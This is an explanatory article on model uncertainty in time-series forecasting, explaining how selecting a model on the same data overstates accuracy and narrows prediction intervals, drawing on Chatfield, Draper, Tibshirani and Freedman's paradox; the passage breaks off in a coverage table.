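# Model uncertainty in forecasting: how choosing a model after seeing the data overstates accuracy

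## What does a forecast interval promise, and what does it take for granted?

Model uncertainty in forecasting is uncertainty about which statistical model, if any, describes the process that produced a set of data. Forecasters rarely know the right model, so they usually try several on the same data, keep the one that fits best, and estimate the likely size of their errors as if they had known that model from the start. The statistician Chris Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, argued that this habit makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. His argument mostly concerns time series, which are repeated observations of one quantity over time, such as monthly sales or quarterly national output.

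### Forecasts, intervals and coverage

A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as sales of 400 units in June. Its horizon is the number of periods between the last observation and the period being forecast. A point forecast doesn't show how far off it may be, which its user often needs to know. In Chatfield's example, a sales manager may ask for one target figure but must still decide how much stock to make. Making too much ties up money, while making too little loses sales.

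A forecast interval, also called a prediction interval, is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a long-run average. With enough data, a confidence interval for an average shrinks to almost nothing, but a forecast interval does not, because next month's value will still vary around the average however well the forecaster knows it.

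An interval's stated probability, most often 95%, is its nominal coverage. Its actual coverage is the share of future values that fall inside intervals made in the same way. When the two agree, the intervals are well calibrated. Even well-calibrated 95% intervals miss one time in twenty, so measuring actual coverage takes a long run of forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, measured it for 136 annual economic series, each covering roughly 150 years. They used the first 48 years of each series to calculate a 68% interval for its average over the next ten years, then moved forward one year and calculated another, repeating this to the end of the data. Then they calculated the share of realized averages that fell inside the intervals, which would be 68% for a perfectly calibrated model.

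The probability applies to one future value at a time. When a retailer makes a separate 95% interval for each of the next twelve months, the chance that at least one month's value falls outside its interval is much larger than 5%. It would be 46% if the twelve errors were independent.

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. In-sample errors, also called residuals for a fitted model, are errors on the data the forecaster used to choose and fit the model. Out-of-sample errors are errors on data used for neither step. Someone using a forecast faces only out-of-sample errors, and Chatfield reports that these typically have a larger variance than the residuals.

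### The standard formula

Most calculated intervals come from one formula:

forecast ± z × √(forecast-error variance)

If the forecasts are right on average, the variance is the average squared error, and its square root is the standard deviation. The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and equals 1.96 for a 95% interval. Hitchcock's course slides, *STAT 520*, give an example using monthly temperatures in Dubuque. The forecast for June 1976 is 68.3 degrees, and the random variation around the seasonal pattern has a standard deviation of 3.7 degrees. The interval is 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 61 to 76 degrees.

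The variance is the hard part, and it normally comes from a model. A forecasting model is a mathematical description of the process behind the data, including its random part. A forecasting method is only a rule for turning past values into a forecast. Exponential smoothing, for example, is a method in which each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation, with weight α, and the previous forecast. This rule yields no variance because it doesn't describe randomness. Statisticians therefore take the variance from a model for which exponential smoothing gives the best possible forecasts. At horizon h it is σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²], where σ² is the variance of the errors one step ahead. Chatfield thinks this is reasonable if those one-step errors show no obvious pattern. But the forecaster is then relying on the assumptions of a model they never chose.

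The formula achieves its nominal coverage under four conditions. The forecaster must know the model's structure, meaning which variables and past values enter it, whether it describes levels or changes, and how its errors are distributed. The forecaster must also know the parameters, the numerical values inside that structure. The errors must follow a normal distribution, so that very large misses are rare and equally likely in either direction. Finally, the process must continue unchanged through the forecast period.

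Non-normal errors are often the easiest of these problems to fix. Economic quantities that grow steadily and cannot fall below zero tend to have errors skewed upwards, and taking logarithms often makes the errors more symmetric. The forecaster can then convert the interval's limits back into the original units without losing coverage. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of forecast error. Standard time-series intervals generally account for only one of them.

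| Source of error | What goes wrong | Does the standard formula count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random shocks | New disturbances arrive after the last observation | Yes |
| Parameters | The data give only estimates of the model's numerical values | Usually not |
| Structure | The model has the wrong form | No |
| A changing process | The future departs from the pattern of the past | No |

A similar list in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates uncertainty about a model's structure into uncertainty about details within a family of models, such as how many past values to include, and uncertainty about whether the family is right at all. The post also notes that intervals from ordinary regression usually do allow for the uncertainty in estimated parameters, so leaving it out is a particular weakness of time-series practice.

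Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, describe it as well known that intervals that ignore parameter uncertainty are too narrow for models that predict a series from its own past. The shortfall is often small. Chatfield notes that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and expects it to matter mainly below about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and for distant horizons. Hyndsight gives the example of a series that moves each period by a constant amount plus a random shock, with 50 observations from which to estimate the constant. A forecast forty steps ahead multiplies any error in the constant by forty, and allowing for that error makes the interval about a third wider.

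### One series, two models

Mistakes about structure can do more damage, as a small example shows. Suppose a series is now 5 above its mean, and its shocks are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster wants a 95% interval for the value ten periods ahead and has two candidate models.

A first-order autoregression describes a series that tends to return to its mean. Each period the series keeps a fixed fraction of its previous distance from the mean and receives a new shock. With a coefficient of 0.8, and with d for the distance from the mean, the rule is:

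dₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × dₜ + shockₜ₊₁

Apply it ten times, and of the original 5 there remains 0.8¹⁰ × 5 = 0.54. That is the point forecast, because the future shocks average zero. The shocks fade at the same rate. The shock of the tenth period counts in full, the ninth period's has a weight of 0.8, the eighth period's a weight of 0.8², and so on back to the first. The variances of independent shocks add up once each weight is squared, so the forecast-error variance is:

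1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + … + 0.8¹⁸ = (1 − 0.8²⁰) / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.75

The square root is 1.66, and 1.96 times that is 3.25. The autoregression gives 0.54 ± 3.25, or roughly −2.7 to 3.8.

A random walk is the same rule with a coefficient of 1. The series has no true mean to return to, so the 5 is its distance from the average of the past data. The best forecast at every horizon is the current value. Each of the ten shocks counts in full, so the forecast error has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The interval is 5 ± 6.20, or −1.2 to 11.2. The variance grows by 1 with every further period, without limit, while the variance of the autoregression never exceeds 2.78.

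Each interval has exactly 95% coverage if its own model is true. If the series is a random walk, the autoregression's interval contains the future value only 34% of the time. If the autoregression is true, the random walk's interval contains the future value 85% of the time.

Starting the series 5 above its mean exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Under the autoregression, the series has a long-run standard deviation of 1.67, so that value is three standard deviations above the mean and might make a forecaster doubt the model. But even if the series started exactly at its mean, where the two point forecasts are the same, the autoregression's interval would contain only 70% of the values that a random walk produced.

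### Can the data tell the models apart?

The models' predictions differ greatly ten periods ahead but very little one period ahead, and forecasters usually fit models using the one-period errors. If the autoregression is true, a forecaster who uses the random walk will make one-step errors with a variance of 1.11 instead of 1, a standard deviation only 5% larger. Thirty observations would typically favor the true model by odds of about five to one if the forecaster already knows the mean and the coefficient, and the evidence is weaker if the forecaster has to estimate them.

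Economists often use a unit-root test here. A series has a unit root if part of every shock to it is permanent, as in a random walk. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes a unit root and rejects that hypothesis only if the estimated coefficient is far enough below 1. In *Relative Power of t Type Tests for Stationary and Unit Root Processes*, Gonzalo and Lee (1996) applied the test to 10,000 simulated series of 100 observations each, with a true coefficient of 0.9. The test rejected a unit root in only 31% of the series when they estimated the mean from the data, and in 18% when they also fitted a trend.

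Gonzalo and Lee's main point was that unit-root tests are no worse than other tests. A comparable test could tell a coefficient of 0.4 from one of 0.5 in only 26% of series. But confusing 0.4 with 0.5 hardly matters to a forecaster. With shocks of standard deviation 1, the intervals ten periods ahead would be ± 2.14 and ± 2.26. Confusing 0.9 with 1 matters more, because those intervals would be ± 4.21 and ± 6.20.

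A coefficient of 0.8, as in the example, is easier to tell apart from a unit root if the mean doesn't change. Edmonds, O'Brien and Podivinsky (1992), in *Unit Root Tests and Mean Shifts*, found that with 100 observations and a stable mean, most of their tests rejected the unit root almost every time until the coefficient reached 0.8. They then added a single jump in the mean, four times the standard deviation of the shocks, without adjusting the tests for it. The tests then almost never rejected the unit root at a coefficient of 0.8. So a change in the process, which is one of the sources of error the standard formula leaves out, can also lead the forecaster to choose the wrong structure.

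The difficulty also arises with real data. *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP* (Rudebusch, 1993) fitted two models to quarterly US output per person from 1948 to 1988. In one, output returned to a steady trend, and the other had a unit root. Both fitted well, with residuals of nearly the same size. But after five years, 15% of a shock to output remained in the trend model, while in the unit-root model the shock had grown to 159% of its original size. Rudebusch simulated 10,000 samples from each model to see whether the Dickey–Fuller test could choose between them. The test result for the actual data was not unusual under either model, so it gave no good reason to discard either.

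Chatfield describes a similar pair of models for a series that rose sharply, and perhaps unforeseeably, towards the end of the data. Both models fit well enough to be plausible, but the one with a unit root gave much wider intervals. These wider intervals were more realistic, though an analyst might have taken their width for a failure to find a good model.

Lunsford and West's results give little support for always using the random walk, with its wider intervals, as the cautious choice. At horizons of 10 and 25 years, the autoregression was among the best-calibrated models for series such as growth in output per person, while the random walk was the best for series such as interest rates. Forecasters therefore have to choose case by case, and Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit-Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, defend the tests as a help in choosing. The forecaster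 in the example will publish either 0.54 ± 3.25 or 5 ± 6.20 as a 95% interval, and in either case the 95% will not allow for the possibility that the other model was right.

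## What did Chatfield argue?

Chatfield, a statistician at the University of Bath, worked on this omission for about a decade. In *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993), he compared the methods for calculating intervals and gave reasons why most intervals are too narrow. *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (1995) extended the criticism to statistics in general, and *Model Uncertainty and Forecast Accuracy* (1996) applied it to time series. The 1998 chapter presented the argument to forecasters. He returned to it in *Confessions of a pragmatic statistician* (2002), after some 35 years in the profession.

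### The argument

Put together, these works make an argument in five steps:

1. A forecaster who tries several model structures and keeps the best-fitting one did not know the structure beforehand.
2. The forecaster then calculates an interval as if they had known it all along.
3. The interval therefore leaves out whatever uncertainty about the structure remains after the search.
4. That uncertainty is usually larger than the uncertainty about parameters, and it may be the largest of all.
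5. So intervals tend to be too narrow, often by enough to matter.

Chatfield calls it "illogical" to search for a model and then forecast as if nobody had needed to search.

His second complaint concerns using the same data to choose a model's structure and to estimate the model. Least-squares theory, the usual mathematics for estimating a model and the size of its errors, assumes that the structure was fixed before anyone saw the data. If the forecaster used the data to choose the structure, the theory no longer applies, and the chosen model appears to fit better than it does. The forecaster then underestimates the random variation around the chosen model, in addition to ignoring the other models. Someone who took the structure from economic theory without any search would avoid this second problem but would still be ignoring the other models. Chatfield therefore argued in 1995 that model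 uncertainty is serious whether the model comes from subject knowledge or from the data.

### Five reasons and a ranking

Chatfield gives five reasons why prediction intervals are too narrow, and model choice is only one of them. Four apply when the standard formula's conditions fail: the model has the wrong structure, its parameters are estimated rather than known, the process changes, or the errors are not normal. He groups outliers and recording mistakes with non-normal errors. The fifth reason is that a forecast that depends on other variables may require forecasts of those variables too.

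Chatfield ranks parameter uncertainty below uncertainty about structure and below outliers. The effect of parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but nothing guarantees that uncertainty about structure will shrink in the same way. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gives a reason, using a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. A model must assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible results, and because the probabilities add up to one, 1,023 of them have to be determined. If the analyst assumes that the observations are independent and that each has the same probability of being "yes", only one number remains. Each further observation doubles the number of possible results, so the number of probabilities to determine grows faster than the data, and the analyst has to exclude nearly all structures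 by assumption.

The evidence for ranking model uncertainty first is weaker. In 2002 Chatfield called it arguably the most serious kind of uncertainty. But in 1998 he had written that major problems with the standard formula generally come from a sudden change in the process, and he offered no measurement that separates the two. He did cite Draper's study of oil-price forecasts, in which only about 20% of the predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future under the selected model. The other 80% included uncertainty about both the structure of the models and the scenarios for supply, demand and growth that economists fed into them. Draper thought the scenarios might well matter most.

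### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had made parts of the argument before. Edward Leamer's book *Specification Searches* (1978) dealt with economists who run many regressions before reporting one. In 1984 Picard and Cook gave the name "optimism principle" to the way a model selected for its fit looks better than it is. By 1989 Urban Hjorth was studying the overconfidence that follows when analysts use the same data to search for a model and to draw conclusions. In 1992 Leo Breiman called the practice a "quiet scandal", a phrase Chatfield repeated in the discussion printed with Draper's paper.

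Draper, who also worked at Bath, made nearly the same argument about statistics in general. Few of the statisticians who discussed his paper disputed the problem he described. John Copas called it an uncomfortable fact that everyone knew and would prefer not to know, and two discussants from the Scottish Agricultural Statistics Service said the paper stated the obvious but people needed reminding of it.

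### Evidence from airline passengers

Chatfield's main numerical evidence comes from a well-known series, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (1998), Faraway and Chatfield fitted thirteen neural networks to the first eleven years and used them to forecast each month of the last year, one month ahead. A neural network is a flexible formula that combines selected past values through intermediate "hidden units". Each extra past value or hidden unit adds parameters. They fitted each network at least 50 times from random starting points and kept the best result. They compared the networks with the standard model for this series, a two-parameter Box–Jenkins model of changes in the logarithm of the passenger numbers.

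The table gives results for five of the models, as standard deviations in thousands of passengers. The in-sample figures already include the usual correction for the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | In-sample error | Out-of-sample error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Jenkins | 2 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, one hidden unit | 6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| Network, lags 1, 2 and 12, two hidden units | 11 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
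| Network, lags 1 and 12, ten hidden units | 41 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| Network, lags 1 to 13, four hidden units | 61 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 4.6 |

Chatfield wrote that out-of-sample errors were typically about twice as large as in-sample errors, and that the ratio was larger for more complicated models. The pattern isn't quite so regular, since the 41-parameter network had a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio follows the in-sample fit more closely than the number of parameters. The 61-parameter network had the smallest in-sample error of the thirteen models and the largest out-of-sample error.

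A forecaster who used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common selection rule, would have chosen that network. The AIC scores a model on its fit and adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and the 61-parameter network had the best score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in the version Faraway and Chatfield used, adds a penalty of nearly 6 per parameter for these data. The six-parameter network had the best BIC of the networks, and its out-of-sample error was a third smaller than the 61-parameter network's. The Box–Jenkins model had a better BIC still.

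The factor of two is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Box–Jenkins model shows it as well. That model had only two parameters, so it was unlikely to overfit much, meaning to fit chance features of the data. Much of its increase in error probably comes from growth in air travel. The seasonal swings in the series grow with its level, and the last year was the busiest. Based on the published monthly figures, errors that stayed a constant percentage of traffic would have been about 1.6 times as large in the last year as in the earlier ones. The remaining excess of about a fifth could easily be chance, since there were only twelve forecasts.

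Growth can't explain the ratio of 4.6 for the largest network, which was tested on the same twelve months. The pattern was similar when Faraway and Chatfield held back eighteen months instead of twelve, with a ratio of 1.7 for the Box–Jenkins model and 5.6 for a network with 25 parameters. But fitting 61 parameters to 119 usable months would lead to overfitting even if the forecaster had never considered another structure. Much of the gap therefore comes from parameter uncertainty, which Chatfield ranks low. The study shows that a poor selection criterion can pick the most overfitted candidate, but it doesn't show how much of a typical interval's shortfall comes from uncertainty about structure.

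### Two models that both fitted

The example from the 1993 paper is closer to the point. This is the series with a sharp rise near the end, to which Chatfield fitted one model that returns to a mean and another with a unit root. The first was a second-order autoregression, or AR(2), in which each value depends on the two before it:

xₜ = a × xₜ₋₁ + b × xₜ₋₂ + shockₜ

Here x is the distance from the mean. The second was an ARIMA(1,1,0), which describes changes instead of levels. Each change is a fixed fraction φ of the previous change, plus a shock:

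xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = φ × (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂) + shockₜ

Moving xₜ₋₁ to the right-hand side gives:

xₜ = (1 + φ) × xₜ₋₁ − φ × xₜ₋₂ + shockₜ

The ARIMA model has the same form as the autoregression, but its coefficients add up to exactly 1. In a stationary AR(2), one that keeps returning to its mean, they add up to less than 1. The two models can therefore have similar coefficients and fit almost equally well, while their prediction intervals differ greatly. With φ = 0.5 and shocks of standard deviation 1, the ARIMA model has coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and its 95% interval ten periods ahead is ± 11.3. If the first coefficient is 1.4 instead, the interval is ± 6.3.

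The statisticians Copas and Eguchi describe a tacit assumption in much applied work that a model's conclusions will be sound if the model fits acceptably. Chatfield's example contradicts this, because both models fitted acceptably but their intervals couldn't both have been right.

The algebra also complicates his ranking. Chatfield says that the difference in width between the two models is much larger than the effect of parameter uncertainty. That is true once the forecaster has chosen one of them. But a forecaster could instead treat a and b as uncertain, with a sum of 1 as one possibility, and the same doubt would then count as parameter uncertainty. Draper remarks that analysts can often divide a model into structure and parameters in more than one way. Whether structure matters more than parameters depends partly on how they divide it.

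### Does the conclusion follow?

A prediction interval only has to allow for the uncertainty about the model that remains after the forecaster has examined the data. If the data clearly favor one structure, treating it as known does little harm. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Andrew Ehrenberg asked why the subject dwelt so much on small samples and weak information when scientists often have plenty of data. Benedikt Pötscher objected to blaming selection. He argued that choosing a single best model is logically sound if later calculations allow for the model having been chosen using the same data, and that the mistake is to use formulas meant for a structure fixed in advance. His argument limits Chatfield's charge of illogic to the second step, treating the chosen model as if it had been known all along, which is where most forecasters go wrong.

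Even a clear winner among the candidates may be the wrong model. Chatfield describes a manufacturer that wanted forecasts from eleven quarterly figures for repairs and spare parts. The figures had risen from 1,579 to 2,722, so a method that extends a trend looked suitable. Chatfield then learned from the company that it was about to stop making the appliance and that the figures covered only machines less than two years old. The series would therefore fall to zero within about two and a half years. Comparing models on those eleven figures could not have revealed this. Michael Lavine raised a related difficulty in the discussion of Draper's paper. As data accumulate, an analyst who considers a fixed list of models will become certain of one of them, even for conditions that nobody has observed.

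Leaving out model uncertainty does not necessarily make an interval too narrow, because a forecaster can also choose a model whose interval is too wide. In the earlier example, if the autoregression is true and the series is at its mean, ± 3.25 is enough, but a forecaster who chose the random walk would publish ± 6.20. In other cases the choice makes almost no difference. Andrew Cairns, who modeled the spread of AIDS, pointed out that epidemic models can differ in details that barely affect the projection, so fixing those details leaves out very little uncertainty. Intervals are too narrow on average only if forecasters tend to choose models that overstate accuracy. Choosing by fit does favor such models, for reasons explained by the mathematics of optimism, but the size of the effect has to be measured from data.

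Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, argued that trying many variables doesn't have to cause overfitting. He said extra information can't be expected to make predictions worse if the analyst starts with realistic probabilities for the size of each variable's effect. He blamed least squares, which uses no such probabilities. Most forecasters Chatfield had in mind used least squares or something like it, so his criticism of their intervals still applies, but Lindley's objection changes the remedy.

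Another dispute concerns checks on the chosen model, such as looking for patterns in its residuals. Chatfield considers these checks tainted if the analyst has already used the same data to formulate the model. Spanos (2000) defends them as a legitimate use of the data if they are severe, which roughly means that a test counts in a model's favor only if it would probably have exposed a fault that was there. The two differ little in practice, because Chatfield also tells forecasters to make such checks. But even if a check can expose a bad model, a 95% interval from a model that passes may not have 95% coverage. Later theory supports Chatfield on this narrower point. Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2018), in *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments*, trace the failure of the classical results to overfitting when analysts choose regression models by a class of common criteria.

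### If no model is true

In 1995 Chatfield remarked that many people would regard a "true" model as a fiction, and he later wrote that most statisticians would agree. This makes his own term "model uncertainty" awkward, because a forecaster can't be uncertain about which candidate is true if all of them are false.

The argument still holds with a small change. A prediction interval needs only a model that gets the distribution of forecast errors about right at the horizon in question, and a false model can do that. Anyone can measure coverage without deciding what the true process is. The forecaster's mistake is then to assume that a model will describe future errors well because it fitted the past well. This fits Chatfield's insistence that forecasters compare models on out-of-sample forecasts.

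The absence of a true model is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to correct the interval by giving each model a probability. In the discussion of Draper's paper, David Cox described a 1988 report on the future incidence of AIDS in England and Wales. The report showed the results of eleven models and named model error as the most important source of error, which it discussed in words, over two pages. Cox doubted that giving the models probabilities would have added anything except "bogus quantification". John Tukey agreed that statisticians badly needed to take account of model uncertainty, but he too rejected probabilities for the models. If one reasonable model gave wide limits, he wanted to use those limits, no matter how many other models gave narrow ones.

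Chatfield was more sympathetic to Draper's Bayesian approach, but he kept using the standard formula in his own work. He describes an insurance dispute where he had to forecast a company's monthly sales from four years of data. A January figure in the first six months was strangely low and nobody could explain it, so he dropped those months. He tried several models on the remaining three and a half years, chose one, and calculated prediction intervals as if it were true, noting in his account that they were probably too narrow. The statisticians on the other side produced quite different forecasts, and the lawyers settled on the average of the two sets.

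## Why does a model chosen on the data look more accurate than it is?

A model fitted to data partly fits the chance errors in those data. New observations will have different chance errors, so the model will fit them less well. Statisticians call the increase in error from the original data to the new observations "optimism", and its average size follows from a short calculation.

The effect is small when a model has few parameters and plenty of data. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) fitted a two-parameter model to 100 field-goal attempts by one football player, using the distance of each kick to predict whether it would succeed. The model got 31 of the 100 wrong. Efron estimated the optimism at only 1.2 percentage points, so the expected error rate on new kicks was about 32%. When he fitted the same model to just 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong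 and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points, because each kick had much more influence on the predictions.

### The optimism formula

Suppose each observation y is a fixed mean plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. Let ŷ be the fitted value for that observation, and let y′ be a new observation made under the same conditions. Write E for the average over many repeated samples. Then:

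E(y′ − ŷ)² − E(y − ŷ)² = 2 × Cov(ŷ, y)

To see why, multiply out the two squares. The old and new observations have the same distribution, so the averages of y² and y′² cancel, and so do the two ŷ² terms. What remains is 2E(yŷ) − 2E(y′ŷ). The new observation played no part in the fitting, so E(y′ŷ) is just the mean of y times the mean of ŷ. The difference is therefore twice the covariance between ŷ and y, which measures how closely a fitted value follows the chance error in its own observation. Averaging over all n observations gives Efron's result for squared error:

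expected optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + … + Cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)]

The derivation makes no assumption about how the forecaster calculated the fitted values, so the formula also applies when a forecaster searches through many models before fitting the final one.

In the simplest case, a forecaster predicts every value with the average of the data. Raising one observation by 1 raises the average by 1/n, so each covariance is σ²/n. The n covariances add up to σ², and the optimism is 2σ²/n. In a linear regression with p coefficients, on variables the forecaster picked before seeing the data, the covariances add up to pσ², and the optimism is 2pσ²/n. The in-sample squared error averages σ²(1 − p/n) and the out-of-sample error σ²(1 + p/n). With five coefficients and 50 observations, these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². Statistical software usually divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, which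 raises the in-sample average to σ² but still leaves it below the out-of-sample error.

The formula gives an average, and a single data set can differ from it considerably. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a curve with five coefficients to 20 simulated points whose errors have a variance of 2. On average, such a fit should have an in-sample error of 1.5 and an out-of-sample error of 2.5. In this sample, they were 1.99 and 2.40.

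The result for p coefficients also assumes that the predictors are fixed numbers. In an autoregression the predictors are earlier values of the same series, so the result holds only approximately, though the approximation improves as the series gets longer.

### What a search adds

The degrees of freedom of a fitting procedure are the sum of the covariances divided by σ². They equal p for p coefficients picked in advance. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calculated how much they increase when an analyst uses the data to pick the variables.

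In the simplest case, the predictors are uncorrelated with one another and have no real relation to the outcome. Each estimated coefficient, divided by its standard error, is a draw z from the standard normal distribution. A predictor adds its z² to the degrees of freedom if the forecaster keeps it, and nothing otherwise. The average of z² is 1, which is why a coefficient picked in advance counts as one parameter. But if the forecaster keeps only predictors with z above 2 or below −2, their average z² is 5.7, so each adds as much optimism as nearly six coefficients picked in advance. On average, four or five out of 100 useless predictors will remain in the model, and together they will use 26 degrees of freedom.

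Keeping only the best predictor doesn't avoid this. Tibshirani cites a 1998 result by Ye, which implies that the degrees of freedom then equal the average value of the largest z². For ten useless candidates that is about 3.8, so a model with one coefficient has the optimism of a model with almost four.

Real predictors are usually correlated, and some of them matter. Tibshirani simulated such a case with 20 observations and ten candidate predictors, and searched for the best-fitting subset. When the chosen subset averaged slightly under three variables, the search used about nine degrees of freedom.

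A search adds very little optimism when the data clearly favor one model. In another of Tibshirani's examples, ten of 100 predictors had very strong effects. A search that kept ten variables found those ten almost every time, so it was equivalent to picking them in advance. A search that kept only five added more than 30 degrees of freedom, because many sets of five fitted almost equally well and the choice between them depended on chance. Optimism depends on how close the candidates are in fit, as well as how many there are.

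A penalty like the AIC's doesn't fully correct for a search over many models. In a regression with known error variance σ², Mallows's Cp, a similar score, correctly estimates out-of-sample error, on average, for any model fixed in advance. But the forecaster picks the model with the lowest score, and that score is probably low partly by luck. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) studies the error that remains after the penalty. It cites a rough calculation by Leo Breiman that, in a search through all subsets of p uncorrelated, useless predictors, the winning model's score understates its total squared error by about 0.84pσ². With 50 candidate predictors and 100 observations, that is 0.42σ² per observation.

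The excess also depends on how the candidate models are related. If each model contains the one before it and none of the predictors matter, the excess is at most ten degrees of freedom, however many models there are. This suggests that choosing the order of an autoregression is much safer than choosing any combination of many lags. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in Tibshirani and Rosset's paper but upholds its main conclusions about choosing subsets of variables.

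The lasso, a popular method, selects variables without this extra optimism. It penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to zero and shrinks the rest. Its degrees of freedom equal the average number of variables it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. If the forecaster then refits the selected variables by ordinary least squares, the extra optimism returns. This supports Lindley's view that least squares, not the number of variables tried, causes overfitting.

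### Why surviving coefficients are too large

The same selection distorts the coefficients of predictors that do matter. Suppose a series depends on its previous value with a true coefficient of 0.3, and a forecaster has 50 observations. A common rule keeps a lag only if its estimated coefficient exceeds 2/√50, or 0.283. The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√50, or 0.141, so by a normal approximation the rule keeps the lag in 55% of samples.

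The estimates from all samples would average 0.3, but those the forecaster keeps are the larger ones. Their average is:

0.3 + 0.141 × φ(a) / [1 − Φ(a)], where a = (0.283 − 0.3) / 0.141

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a. The result is 0.40, a third too large. A first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.40 explains 16% of the variance in the series, while one with a coefficient of 0.3 explains 9%, so the forecaster will believe the past is more informative than it is.

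The exaggeration is worst for weak effects. Selection would keep a lag with a true coefficient of 0.1 in only about 10% of samples, and its estimates in those samples would average 0.35. If the true coefficient were 0.6, selection would nearly always keep the lag, and the average estimate would be almost exactly right.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, found the same pattern in simulated regressions with 40 observations. One of the eight predictors had a true coefficient of 0.05, and the others had no effect. They used stepwise selection, which adds or removes predictors one at a time according to statistical significance. When stepwise selection kept the weak predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value.

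They also tested stepwise selection on 20 useless predictors. The 95% confidence intervals for the coefficients it kept contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. The software's default setting allowed predictors with p-values up to 0.15 to enter the model. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. With a limit of 0.05, none of the intervals would have contained zero, because a predictor would enter the model only if its coefficient's 95% interval excluded zero.

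### Experiments with useless predictors

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that a model chosen on the data can look convincing even when its predictors are unrelated to the outcome. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, treated one column as the outcome, and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept only the predictors with p-values below 0.25 and ran a second regression on the same rows. He wrote that the result would be "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power."

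Freedman repeated the experiment only ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| | All 50 predictors | Predictors that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 50% | 31% |
| F statistic for the whole regression | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value for the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression's p-value of 0.50 correctly indicated nothing unusual, since 50 useless predictors will explain about half the variance of 100 observations by chance. The second regression explained less of the variance but looked far more convincing, because the significance test did not account for the screening. About 12 or 13 predictors would usually pass the screen. That many useless predictors picked in advance would explain about 12.5% of the variance, but the ones that passed explained 31%. The second regression's fit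 was therefore as optimistic as that of a regression with about 31 degrees of freedom chosen in advance.

Forecasters also search when they drop outliers or take logarithms after seeing the data. Draper describes a larger simulation from 1991 in which Adams tested 114 strategies for building a regression. The strategies combined variable selection, transformations of the predictors and the outcome, and a rule for rejecting outliers. Adams varied the number of observations from 10 to 70 and predictors from 5 to 30. The predictors were never related to the outcome, so the p-values for the whole regression should have averaged 0.5. Under the most opportunistic strategies they averaged well below 0.001, and under every strategy that used stepwise selection or Cp they averaged below 0.01. Draper was troubled by how much some of the worst strategies resembled textbook advice.

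Both experiments used data with no real effects, which is the worst case for a search. Foster and Stine (2006), in *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression*, included one real effect, the relationship between McDonald's stock and the S&P 500 index. They modeled 48 monthly returns on the stock using the return on the index and 50 columns of random numbers. Stepwise selection kept the index and 16 of the random columns. The model explained 91% of the variance in the stock's returns, and its residuals had a standard deviation of 0.030, compared with 0.079 for the returns.

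New random numbers would have no connection to new returns, but the model would still multiply them by its 16 spurious coefficients. Based on the published coefficients, this would add to each forecast an error with a standard deviation of about 0.096. A forecaster would do better to predict the average return every month. Foster and Stine calculated an upper confidence limit of 0.135 for the standard deviation of the errors, allowing for the search. The usual calculation gave 0.038.

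This example was extreme because it had more candidates than observations. Foster and Stine cite earlier simulations by Berk that used 4 to 15 predictors and more than twice as many observations, and there the estimated error variance was off by up to 25%. In *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) suggest that the problem becomes a practical concern when there is more than one variable for every four observations. A forecaster with 48 monthly observations would pass that point with 13 candidates, and could easily do so by trying every lag up to 13 months.

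### From understated error to lost coverage

Suppose forecast errors are normal and average zero, but their true standard deviation is r times the one the forecaster assumed. A 95% interval extends 1.96 assumed standard deviations on each side of the forecast, which is only 1.96/r true ones. Its actual coverage is therefore:

2Φ(1.96/r) − 1

For an 80% interval, 1.28 replaces 1.96.

| True standard deviation ÷ assumed (r) | Actual coverage of a 95% interval | Actual coverage of an 80% interval |
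|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 1.1 | 93% | 76% |
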